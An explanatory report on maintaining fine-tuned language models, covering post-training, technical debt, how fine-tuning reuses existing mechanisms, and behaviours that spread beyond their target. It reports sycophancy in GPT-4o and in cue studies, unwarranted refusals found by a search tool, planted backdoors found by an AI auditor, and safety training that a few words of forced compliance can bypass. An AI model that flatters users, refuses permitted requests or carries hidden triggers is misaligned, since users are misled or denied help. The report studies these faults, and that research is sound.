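# Maintaining and Controlling Heavily Modified Deep Learning Systems

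## What does it mean to maintain and control a trained network?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's output fits a set of examples. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains networks with many layers. Today's chatbots and coding assistants run on large language models, which are deep networks that generate text a piece at a time.

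Companies rarely deploy a trained network without changing it after its first training run. They train it further, correct facts in it, compress it, add instructions and filters around it, and repeat much of this for the next version. The deployed system therefore combines changes made at different times, often by different people. Maintaining it means finding and fixing its faults, and controlling it means getting it to behave as intended. Software engineers have dealt with both problems for decades, but they could usually read the program they were working on.

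### From base model to assistant

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. The result is a base model. It holds a great deal of knowledge, but the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is generally not yet suited to practical use. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, since many web pages continue that way.

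Post-training covers all later training that shapes behaviour. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference training often follows. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and train a separate reward model to predict which one people prefer. They then train the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes direct preference optimisation, which takes less compute and doesn't use a reward model. It trains the language model directly to favour the better response over the worse one, while limiting how far the model drifts from a fixed reference copy.

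Reinforcement learning (RL) can also use scores from a program that checks answers. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem, and the checker gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one. If two are right, the average score is 0.25. The procedure subtracts this average from each score, giving 0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one, then shifts the weights to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, therefore remarks that RL cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes.

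Few developers publish the size of each training stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did so in *Olmo 3* for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and also released the data, code and intermediate versions. For their reasoning model with 32 billion weights, the later stages are tiny compared with the first.

| Stage | What the model trains on | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
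| Pre-training (main run) | Web pages, academic papers, code | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| SFT | Example responses | 2.25 million |
| Preference training | Pairs of a better and a worse response | 200,000 |
| RL | Prompts whose responses receive scores | 100,000 |

Pre-training, including two short stages that extend it, took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. The team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings because they could predict little from theory about which would work. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) version they kept is a weighted average of two separate runs.

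In commercial products, this work continues after release. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which teams revise the preference data, reward models and safety policies. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, went through five major updates in about a year. Each update involved new post-training and often combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately.

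### Five changes to one assistant

To distinguish the other kinds of change, suppose a travel insurer downloads a model that has already been post-trained and wants it to answer customers' questions about claims.

The insurer begins by fine-tuning the model on 5,000 example conversations. To save memory, its engineers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of adapter weights and keeps the base model fixed (*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, 2026). The adapter adds the product BA to a weight matrix W, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 contains 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many. The engineers can remove the adapter later if they keep it separate from W.

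Then the insurer extends its deadline for claims from 30 days to 60, but the assistant keeps answering 30. The engineers apply a model edit, a calculated change to a small part of the weights that is meant to replace one fact and leave the rest alone. Some weeks later, a former customer asks the insurer to delete her records, a few of which had slipped into the example conversations. The engineers use unlearning, which is further training to make the model less likely to reproduce the chosen material. This training usually includes other examples to preserve the model's remaining abilities. The engineers then compress the model by quantisation, which here means storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Each stored value can now take only 16 levels, down from 65,536.

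For the fifth change, the engineers add parts outside the weights. They write a system prompt, which is fixed text that the software puts before every conversation, and include an instruction never to promise a payout. They also install a filter that blocks messages containing card numbers and a monitor that flags odd conversations for staff. These parts are add-ons, whereas fine-tuning, editing, unlearning and compression are modifications of the weights themselves. Either an add-on or a modification can serve as a patch, a change that corrects one known fault, as the edit to the deadline did.

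### Four maintenance tasks

A month later, the assistant tells a customer that she has 30 days to file. How hard this error is to correct depends on the system's maintainability. The international standard for software quality, ISO/IEC 25010:2023, defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a product. The software-architecture site arc42, which reproduces this definition, also includes another source's warning that the measure may depend on who does the work and how skilled they are. Maintaining a network consists of four tasks: finding the cause of a fault, correcting the fault, predicting the side effects of the correction, and verifying the result.

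In an ordinary program, the deadline is probably a constant in a file. A programmer searches for it, changes it from 30 to 60, checks which other functions use it and runs the tests. Many real faults are more difficult than this, but the programmer can usually trace them to lines that somebody wrote.

The insurer's engineers have nothing comparable to search. The old deadline may have survived because the edit changed the answer to one phrasing of the question but not to another. Rounding to 4 bits may have erased the edit, or the unlearning may have disturbed it. Or someone may have pasted an old policy document into the system prompt, which would be the easiest cause to find because people can read a prompt. Each guess needs its own experiment, and some need an earlier copy of the weights that the insurer may not have kept. Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) had already raised a more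 basic problem in *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, the report of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, which is that it may not be clear whether a fault comes from the model or from the data it learned from.

Such searches took time even before anyone stacked changes on language models. In *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning*, Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues (2018) studied seven industrial projects. In one, a system for valuing real estate, someone tidying the code accidentally switched on a setting that shuffled the data. Performance fell, and the team took several days to find out why. In a weather-forecasting project, a network that compressed weather data produced blurred output, and the team ran several hundred experiments over two weeks before tracing the blur to a single operation that discarded too much detail. Both problems had a specific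 cause, but the causes were hard to trace because a network in training may give developers little more than one overall error figure.

Correcting the error is also less direct than replacing a wrong number with the right one. The insurer's engineers can edit the model again, fine-tune it on conversations that mention 60 days, or add a line to the system prompt.

Side effects are harder still to foresee, because engineers have no list of what depends on a given weight, as a compiler can produce for a constant in a program. After the first release of Olmo 3's reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues continued its RL for another 21 days. The model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Its score on AlpacaEval, which judges chat responses, fell from 74.2 to 69.1, even though general chat was one of the four domains in the RL data. That fall is about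 four times the run-to-run variation the team had measured for the test, so it is probably not due to chance. Most other scores barely moved. In a smaller trial, when the team added instruction-following examples to an SFT mixture, the score on one instruction test rose from 35.7 to 70.4 and the score on a coding test fell from 35.4 to 25.0.

The team caught these losses because it had tests for chat and coding. Verification misses problems that nobody has thought to test for. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had done well in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy.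 In its early assessment, OpenAI wrote that several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have made the model sycophantic. One was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

### Control without understanding

Controllability is a separate property that describes how reliably people can make a system behave as intended without causing unintended changes. ISO's 2024 technical specification, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, covers topics such as observing a system's state, transferring control of it and reacting to uncertainty, which have more to do with operating a system than with repairing it.

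In the sycophancy episode, the company had considerable control over the product but only a provisional diagnosis of the fault. Late on the Sunday, two days after completing the release, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On the Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. When it published its account on 2 May, it was still working to understand what had happened. Its control was also coarse, since a rollback discards any improvements in an update along with the fault. Conversely, a team may know exactly which examples taught a model a bad habit and still have no easy way to remove it.

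### Technical debt and entanglement

Software engineers' standard explanation for why systems become harder to maintain with age is technical debt, the extra maintenance work that later results from choices that save effort now. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a short report on a program for managing investments, Cunningham (1992) compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. The code may work and satisfy the customer, but the time programmers later spend on its flaws is interest, and they repay the loan by rewriting the code. A little debt speeds development if it is repaid promptly, but too much makes a program "unmasterable", with each programmer confined to a speciality and the product inflexible.

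The debt metaphor fits networks poorly when it comes to repayment. A programmer can repay some of the debt by rewriting one module, but the nearest equivalent for a network is to return to an earlier version of the weights and retrain with all the corrections included. For a model like Olmo 3, that means repeating days of work on a large cluster.

In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues applied the idea of technical debt to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, drawing on their experience at Google. They argued that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and additional ones, because data helps to determine what the system does. Entanglement is the main additional problem. It means that changing one part or behaviour also changes others, which they named the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".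 For example, if one input to a model starts to follow a different pattern, the best weights for all the other inputs may change. Adding or removing an input, or changing a learning setting, can have the same effect.

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in the training data the two inputs are always equal and the target is twice their common value. Any weights that add up to 2 then predict perfectly, such as 2 and 0 or 5 and −3. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, determines which of these pairs training favours. The usual penalty is proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 34 for 5 and −3, 4 for 2 and 0, and 2 for 1 and 1. With a very small penalty, training therefore gives each input a weight of almost exactly 1.

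Now another team stops collecting the second input. When the first input is 3, the target is still 6, but the model predicts 3. Retraining raises the remaining weight from 1 to 2, even though neither the first input nor its relation to the target has changed. The old weight depended on the second input being present, so an engineer who inspected it in isolation would have misjudged how the first input relates to the target. Sculley and colleagues observed that many learning methods split credit between correlated inputs in this way, which makes a model brittle if the correlation later changes.

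Suppose instead that nobody retrains the model, and someone corrects its halved predictions by adding a second model that doubles them. Later the owners of the original model retrain it properly. Its weight goes to 2, but the second model still doubles its output, so the system predicts 12 where the target is 6. A series of models, each built to correct the output of the one before, is called a correction cascade. Sculley and colleagues warned that a cascade can end in an "improvement deadlock", where making any component more accurate makes the system worse. They recommended teaching the original model the corrections directly, or else accepting the extra work of a separate model.

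The CACE slogan is too strong if taken literally. It was based on engineering experience rather than measurements, and most of Olmo 3's scores remained stable through three more weeks of RL. It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that engineers cannot assume in advance which behaviours will stay the same.

Later writers extended the idea to models that one team takes over from another. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025), a study of open-source projects that reuse pre-trained models, warns that silent updates to such a model can degrade what others have built on it. *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies of debt that harms a system's performance and ability to scale. Language models have had less attention, although prompts and agent software can also accumulate debt. A mid-2025 survey, *Software Engineering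 for Large Language Models*, described research on maintaining these models as limited, particularly on technical debt.

### Harm, cost and avoidability

Technical debt has no agreed unit of measurement, as Sculley and colleagues conceded. It is easy to confuse three questions that require different evidence.

One question is whether stacking changes causes harm. Comparing copies of the same model with and without the other changes, or with the changes in a different order, can help answer this. Bad behavior in a system with many changes is not enough evidence, because a single change could be to blame. OpenAI suspected a combination of changes in April 2025, but its account includes no such comparison.

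Repairs take working hours, computing time and skill, but a more heavily modified system does not necessarily need more of them. It took two weeks to explain the blurred weather data in a system still in early testing. Restoring the old GPT-4o took about a day, though this withdrew the faulty update without repairing it.

Arpteg and colleagues thought that part of the difficulty was unavoidable, because if a problem is complex and the model irreducible, an accurate explanation of the model will be as complex as the model itself. Sculley and colleagues wrote more about things a team can change, such as keeping fixed, versioned copies of its inputs and rewarding people who remove complexity. Both can be right, since some of the trouble may lie in the networks and some in the way people work on them. Better habits and tools can remove only the trouble that comes from how people work. Removing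 the rest would require networks built or trained differently.

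## What does fine-tuning change inside a network?

Most of the evidence so far supports the view that fine-tuning mainly changes when and how strongly a network uses mechanisms that pre-training has already built. How fine-tuning changes a network affects how much of the maintenance trouble lies in the network itself. An engineer could in principle find and remove a separate mechanism if fine-tuning built one for each new behaviour, but there might be nothing to find if it scattered tiny changes over all the weights.

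### From changed weights to changed activations

Fine-tuning follows the same procedure as pre-training, with fewer examples and smaller steps. For each batch of examples, the procedure computes a gradient, which is how much the error would change for each weight if that weight alone rose slightly. It then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the error. The learning rate scales these steps. In fine-tuning it is often between a tenth and a thousandth of the average rate in pre-training, according to *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023).

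A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called its hidden state. Each layer computes another list of the same length from the hidden state and adds the two together. It computes this list using attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons, which respond to patterns in the token's own hidden state. If fine-tuning changes the weights in layer 5, that layer adds something different, so every later layer receives a different input and its activations can change even if its own weights haven't.

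The travel insurer's adapter shows how narrow such a change can be. For an input x, the adapter adds BAx to the output of the original matrix. The adapter has rank 8, so A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to eight, which means the adapter can respond to only eight features of the input at that matrix. B then uses those eight numbers as weights in a sum of eight fixed vectors, so the adapter can add only combinations of those vectors. It still changes the network's behaviour because the rest of the network processes what it adds.

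Gradient descent also makes larger changes to the outgoing weights of units that are already active. Suppose a network's output is v₁h₁ + v₂h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two existing units. On a new example, h₁ is 3, h₂ is 0.1, and the output is too low by 1. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.05, one step adds 0.05 × 1 × 3 = 0.15 to v₁ and 0.05 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.005 to v₂. This raises the output by 0.45 through the first unit and by 0.0005 through the second, a 900-fold difference. RL is further biased towards what the model already does, since it can reinforce only the attempts the model makes. Despite both biases, training can still build new mechanisms over many steps.

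### Old abilities under a thin wrapper

Jain and colleagues tested the idea on small networks whose abilities they could specify exactly. They trained a language model on strings from an artificial grammar and taught it, among other tasks, to count the letter a. Then they fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so the network could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding 1. On the string "aab", this shortcut gives 3, although there is only one b.

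The network used the shortcut when its earlier training had included few b's. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 of its neurons, it could count a's again and became worse at the new task. They called the deleted part a wrapper. If f is the old ability, the fine-tuned network computes g(f(x)), where g is a small transformation such as "add 1". A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the activations, could still recover the number of a's from the middle of the fine-tuned network.

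They also trained the network to count a's again. It took about 3,000 steps to do this perfectly. A comparison network that had first learned only to count b's took about 4,500 steps and needed a larger learning rate, so the saving was fairly modest. When the earlier training had included plenty of b's, the ability to count a's returned after 100 to 1,000 steps.

The same pattern appeared in a somewhat more realistic test with models that write short children's stories. The team fine-tuned models to stop writing plot twists and then trained them to write twists again. Before retraining, one of these models wrote twists in 12 per cent of its stories, as did a control model that had never trained on twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, the figures were 56 per cent for the fine-tuned model and 31 per cent for the control, and after 300 steps they were 69 and 44. By 3,000 steps the control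 had overtaken it, with 81 per cent against 75. The fine-tuned model's early lead is what one would expect if fine-tuning had hidden the ability to write twists but left most of it intact.

This result should be read cautiously for two reasons. The researchers planted the shortcut themselves, which made a thin wrapper an unusually good solution. At a higher learning rate, the probes recovered the old count less well in some networks, and the attention patterns changed when the data offered no shortcut. The researchers also define an ability broadly. A network has it if a linear formula can read the right result from some layer, even if the network never uses that result. Researchers could therefore recover the abilities that survived fine-tuning, but a user might never see them.

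*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2025) found that safety training is also shallow in that it mainly affects the start of a response. On harmful answers, the next-token probabilities of safety-trained chat models differed from those of their base models mostly in the first few tokens. Base models refused far more often when the researchers began the response with a few words of refusal. Similarly, a few words of compliance at the start often led safety-trained models to comply.

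Training that changes only how a model begins its responses can appear to have changed its behaviour thoroughly. Suppose a base model opens its response to a harmful request with a refusal 2 per cent of the time, and safety training raises this to 98 per cent. If a model that has begun to refuse nearly always continues to refuse, the training has reversed the usual outcome without changing the probabilities of what follows a given opening. Tests that examine only complete responses would not distinguish this from a deeper change.

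### Measuring how much fine-tuning contributes

Both findings concern particular tasks. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025), short for Tuning Contribution, introduces a measure that applies to any prompt and any fine-tuned language model of the usual design, if the base model is also available.

The calculation follows the fine-tuned model's forward pass, the sequence of steps that turns a prompt into a prediction. At layer l the hidden state is xₗ. The researchers give this same xₗ to the corresponding layer of the base model and call its output the pre-training component, Pₗ. The fine-tuning component, Fₗ, is the fine-tuned layer's output minus Pₗ. The next hidden state is then exactly

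xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Pₗ + Fₗ.

They repeat this for every layer, then add up the P's and the F's separately at the last token. They measure the size of each total by summing the absolute values of its entries. TuCo is the size of the F total divided by the sum of the two sizes. It ranges from 0, when fine-tuning contributes nothing, to 1.

For example, a model might have two layers and a hidden state of two numbers. In the first layer, the base weights would add (3, 1) and the fine-tuned weights add (3, 2), so F is (0, 1). In the second layer, the base weights would add (2, −1) and the fine-tuned weights add (1, 0), so F is (−1, 1). The P's sum to (5, 0), which has size 5, and the F's sum to (−1, 2), which has size 3. TuCo is therefore 3 / (5 + 3), or 0.375. The second layer's P differs from what the base model would have computed on its own, because the input to that layer already includes the first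 layer's F.

Nuti and colleagues also proved a bound on how far apart the two models' final hidden states can be. Let β be the largest value that the ratio reaches at any depth, counting all tokens. Then the distance between the final hidden states is at most

L × S × (1 + K)ᴸ × β / (1 − β),

where L is the number of layers, S is the largest output the base model's layers can produce, and K is the most that a layer's output can change for each unit of change in its input. The power of L appears because a small difference in an early layer passes through all the later ones, and each can enlarge it by a factor of up to 1 + K. The last factor is 0 when β is 0, about 0.11 when β is 0.1, and 9 when β is 0.9.

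The bound guarantees that a sufficiently small fine-tuning component leaves the final hidden state nearly unchanged. It is very loose as a numerical estimate, since with 32 layers and K equal to 1, the factor (1 + K)ᴸ is already about 4.3 billion. The final states can also be close even when β is large. The bound doesn't apply directly to TuCo, which uses the total over all layers, where early and later contributions can cancel.

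The experiments are better evidence that the ratio measures something real. The researchers multiplied the fine-tuning component by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 and left the base component unchanged. A factor of 1.25 made the chat model Llama 2 13B agree with statements of Christian belief 24 per cent more. On a 57-subject test of general knowledge, choosing the best factor for each subject improved scores significantly in 71 per cent of subjects, though the average gains were below 3 per cent. TuCo was also higher for chat prompts than for excerpts from web pages, as expected if fine-tuning matters most on the kind of text it used. In eight of nine models, a random chat prompt scored higher than a random excerpt at least 89 per cent of the time. In the ninth, it did so 63 per cent of the time. These models had at most 13 billion weights and are now several generations old.

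TuCo cannot show whether fine-tuning reuses mechanisms the base model already had, because the split exists for every fine-tuned model, whatever changed inside it. If fine-tuning doubles the output of an existing neuron, the fine-tuning component contains a copy of that neuron's original output, which looks just like the contribution of a new neuron. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to identify particular units and intervene on them.

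### A mechanism that predates post-training

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, did this for a mild form of sycophancy, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly but switches to a wrong option after the user adds "I think the answer is B." The researchers call the added text a cue and the switch caving. They also used three other kinds of cue: an invented earlier reply in which the model seems to choose the wrong option, an irrelevant fact about that option, and an earlier example in which the same question has a wrong label. The study covered six families of models with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion weights. Two of them, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 (a predecessor of Olmo 3), have public copies from each stage of post-training.

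The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran a model on the same question with and without the cue, and replaced the outputs of chosen attention heads in the cued run with those from the uncued run. If this restores the correct answer, those heads carry the cue's influence. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, patching eight heads reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the answer switches, with all four kinds of cue pooled. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 per cent. In a 14-billion-weight model, the effect was spread across more heads.

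Gupta and colleagues found that much of the earlier evidence that alignment training produced these heads was due to the format of the test. Aligned models had seemed to cave more than base models, but four of the six base models could hardly answer a question correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which both kinds of model can read, base models caved often, and post-training significantly lowered the rate in four of the six families. When the researchers copied some of the base model's weights for these heads into the aligned model, its rate of caving barely changed, so those weights do not account for the difference between the two models.

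Very little training was enough for the heads to start influencing the model's answers. After LoRA fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations that contained no cues, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B caved in chat format at least as often as a version given full supervised fine-tuning on 939,000 examples. Patching the same eight heads reversed 54 to 73 per cent of the new switches, compared with 3 per cent or less for random heads. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of computer code raised caving to about the same level.

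The researchers could also produce the effect without changing any weights. When they placed eight generic turns of dialogue before the question, the base model's rate of caving rose from 22 to 69 per cent on a set of questions that an aligned model had got wrong by caving. The same eight texts had no such effect when they were formatted as plain questions and answers. This is the study's strongest evidence for reuse, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged and so can only activate mechanisms the base model already has.

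The final RL stage of post-training then strengthened the mechanism. In 12 of 13 comparisons, cues shifted a model's answer probabilities more after this stage than before it. To locate the change, the team swapped attention patterns between the two versions in six middle layers, just below the heads that attend most to the cued option. For suggested answers, this moved each version 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's level. The first control test in Tulu 3 failed because some random sets of layers moved behaviour about as much. Those sets happened to include a layer with one of the important heads. When a second round excluded such layers, all 20 random sets in each family moved behaviour less than 30 per cent of the way.

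That RL stage scored answers for correctness and did not reward agreement with the user. When GPT-4o became sycophantic in 2025, OpenAI suspected that a training signal based on users' approval had contributed, but the results from Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 suggest that cue-following can also grow without such a signal. The training recipe also matters, since Meta's own chat model, built from the same base as Tulu 3, was clearly less susceptible to cues.

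Fine-tuning seems to have changed a different part of the network in the cue study than in the wrapper experiments. Jain and colleagues found wrappers mostly in the later half of a network, where they altered the output of an old ability. In the cue study, the important changes came before the old mechanism and altered its input. An engineer who inspected only the eight heads would miss the cause, because their weights do much the same thing in the base model.

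The study's conclusion that post-training did not build this mechanism is well supported for multiple-choice questions but less so elsewhere. The heads played only a modest part when models answered in their own words, and several tests missed thresholds that the team had set in advance. Post-training may also have changed these heads in ways the copied weights did not capture.

### What individual neurons do after fine-tuning

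Neurons offer a second test. A neuron has one fixed output vector, and when it fires it adds that vector, multiplied by its activation, to the hidden state. A single neuron often fires on unrelated text, so for years researchers thought neurons were too muddled to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons add. One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B fires both for a password-cracking tool named John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

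If neurons have stable functions, researchers can check whether fine-tuning preserves them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. They used models that researchers had deliberately given a fault, such as a backdoor (bad behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger). They concluded that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pre-training. They also studied unlearning, which mostly appeared to hide knowledge without removing it.

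The researchers then tested whether this reuse helps an auditor find out what a model learned in fine-tuning. The figures come from a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The researchers collected 68 LoRA adapters, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 clean ones for comparison. The hidden behaviours included false beliefs and assumptions about a user's gender. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, was not told how any of the models had been trained. It audited each of the 58 models with a hidden behaviour three times with each of three sets of tools, for a total of 174 audits per set.

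| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40 per cent |
| Outputs, plus pushing the model along the main directions of the fine-tuning change | 61 per cent |
| Both of these, plus readings from neurons | 75 per cent |

One adapter made a model mention Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the auditor's test prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor still identified it in all three attempts using neuron readings.

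Only the rise from 61 to 75 per cent can be attributed to the neurons, not the full rise from 40. That rise is consistent with reuse, because labels for a base model's neurons would help little if fine-tuning had given those neurons new functions. But the test is indirect. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged whether the audits were correct, and the percentages exclude the clean models, so they do not measure false alarms. Adapters are small modifications by design, which probably makes reuse more likely than in a long RL run like the one for Olmo 3. None of these studies examined post-training on that scale.

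### Easier to trace, harder to isolate

Reuse makes it easier to find the cause of a fault. An engineer can study the base model's heads and neurons once, then look for the same units in each later version. The search can also be narrow, as when eight heads accounted for most of the caving in models with billions of weights. Work on comparing versions of a model depends heavily on this continuity.

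Correcting the fault is harder, because other behaviour may depend on the same units. Gupta and colleagues reduced a small Gemma 2 model's attention to the text of the cue to a tenth of its normal strength. This removed 75 per cent of the caving that the cue had added, but when the cue pointed to the right option, it also removed 76 per cent of the accuracy that the cue had added. If the insurer's engineers tried this, their assistant might stop agreeing with a customer who insists on the old deadline, but it might also take less notice of one who corrects it about the date of her accident.

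Safety training has a similar difficulty. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) traced the safety behaviour of several older models to about 5 per cent of their neurons. The most important of these overlapped substantially with the neurons that mattered most for helpfulness, but were distinct from those for reasoning. The two kinds of training needed different activations from the shared neurons. Setting these neurons to the activations that helpfulness training produces made the models less safe, and setting them to those that safety training produces made the models less helpful.

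Facts also share neurons. According to 凤凰网, Shone and Dunlap had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to erase 15 of the 18 facts they tested. After they intervened on the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges instead of García Márquez, because the remaining neurons still pointed to a famous Latin American writer. A customer who asked the question would have no sign that anyone had removed neurons.

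## Why do changes in behaviour spread beyond their target?

Facts share neurons, so erasing one fact can damage others. Ordinary training has a similar problem. It corrects a network's outputs on a limited set of examples, but the weights it changes also help produce other outputs. Training a change into one kind of response can therefore change other kinds too.

### What the training examples leave open

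Suppose training takes one small step to correct an error e on an input x. Let g(x) be the list of numbers showing how strongly each weight affects the output for x. The step adds η × e × g(x) to the weights, where η is the learning rate, so the output for a different input x′ changes by about

η × e × (g(x) · g(x′)).

The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The total is zero if the two outputs depend on different weights, or if the effects happen to cancel. The loss on x, which measures error, can be reduced without meeting either condition.

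For example, developers might reward a chatbot for whimsical metaphors, but only when its system prompt asks for a playful style. Let a·n + b·m be the part of the log-odds of whimsy that training can change, where n is 1 if the playful prompt is present and 0 if not, and m is 1 whenever the answer contains a metaphor. In every training example n and m are both 1, so each step raises a and b by the same amount. Once the log-odds with the prompt have risen by 2, a and b have each risen by 1, so the odds of whimsy are 7.4 times their original value with the prompt and 2.7 times without it.

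Raising a alone by 2 would have fit the training examples equally well and changed nothing when the prompt was absent. To make training favour that solution, the developers would need to add examples without the prompt in which plain metaphors score higher.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case that closely resembles this example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

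GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often. A second analysis found the mentions concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful language and enthusiasm for science. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other ChatGPT responses.

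The prompt explained part of the style, but staff suspected that training was amplifying it. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare RL outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets.

OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. In the example above, this would mean that almost all of the increase was in b rather than a.

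Training the model on its own outputs could then reinforce the habit. RL made creature words more common in the outputs, some of those outputs became SFT examples, and SFT made the model still more likely to use the words. Staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These corrections came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before staff found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the developer prompt, which works like a system prompt.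 It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back.

The evidence that the Nerdy reward was the cause is good but circumstantial. OpenAI did not report retraining a model without that reward, so something else in the same training could have raised both rates.

### Behaviours that attach to the wrong cue

Outside researchers can run such comparisons on models whose training data is public, as Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) did with Tulu 3 in *Chunky Post-Training*. Developers usually assemble post-training data from separate blocks, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. The prompts in a block often also share incidental features, such as formal wording or a certain layout. A model can learn to produce the behaviour whenever a prompt has one of those features, even where the behaviour makes no sense.

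When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The researchers then tried 2+5=7 in dozens of phrasings, 20 times each. Haiku always answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" It could evidently do the arithmetic, but some phrasings triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

The team built a search tool called SURF to find such failures. It starts from a description of the misplaced behaviour and a long list of prompt features, such as "the query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features. The model under test answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. Features of the prompts that caused the worst failures are more likely to appear in the next round.

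The team ran SURF on models from late 2025. For each behaviour, SURF returned 75 prompts, and the team measured what share of them caused a real failure. For unwarranted refusals, the share was 100 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini, but 13 per cent for Gemini 3 and 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. For needless mathematics, it ranged from 0 to 24 per cent. These figures come from a deliberate search, and ordinary users would meet far fewer failures. When the researchers rephrased the prompts and sampled new answers, the average failure rate was still generally in the tens of per cent, so the failures were not flukes of wording. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures in Claude models but did not eliminate them.

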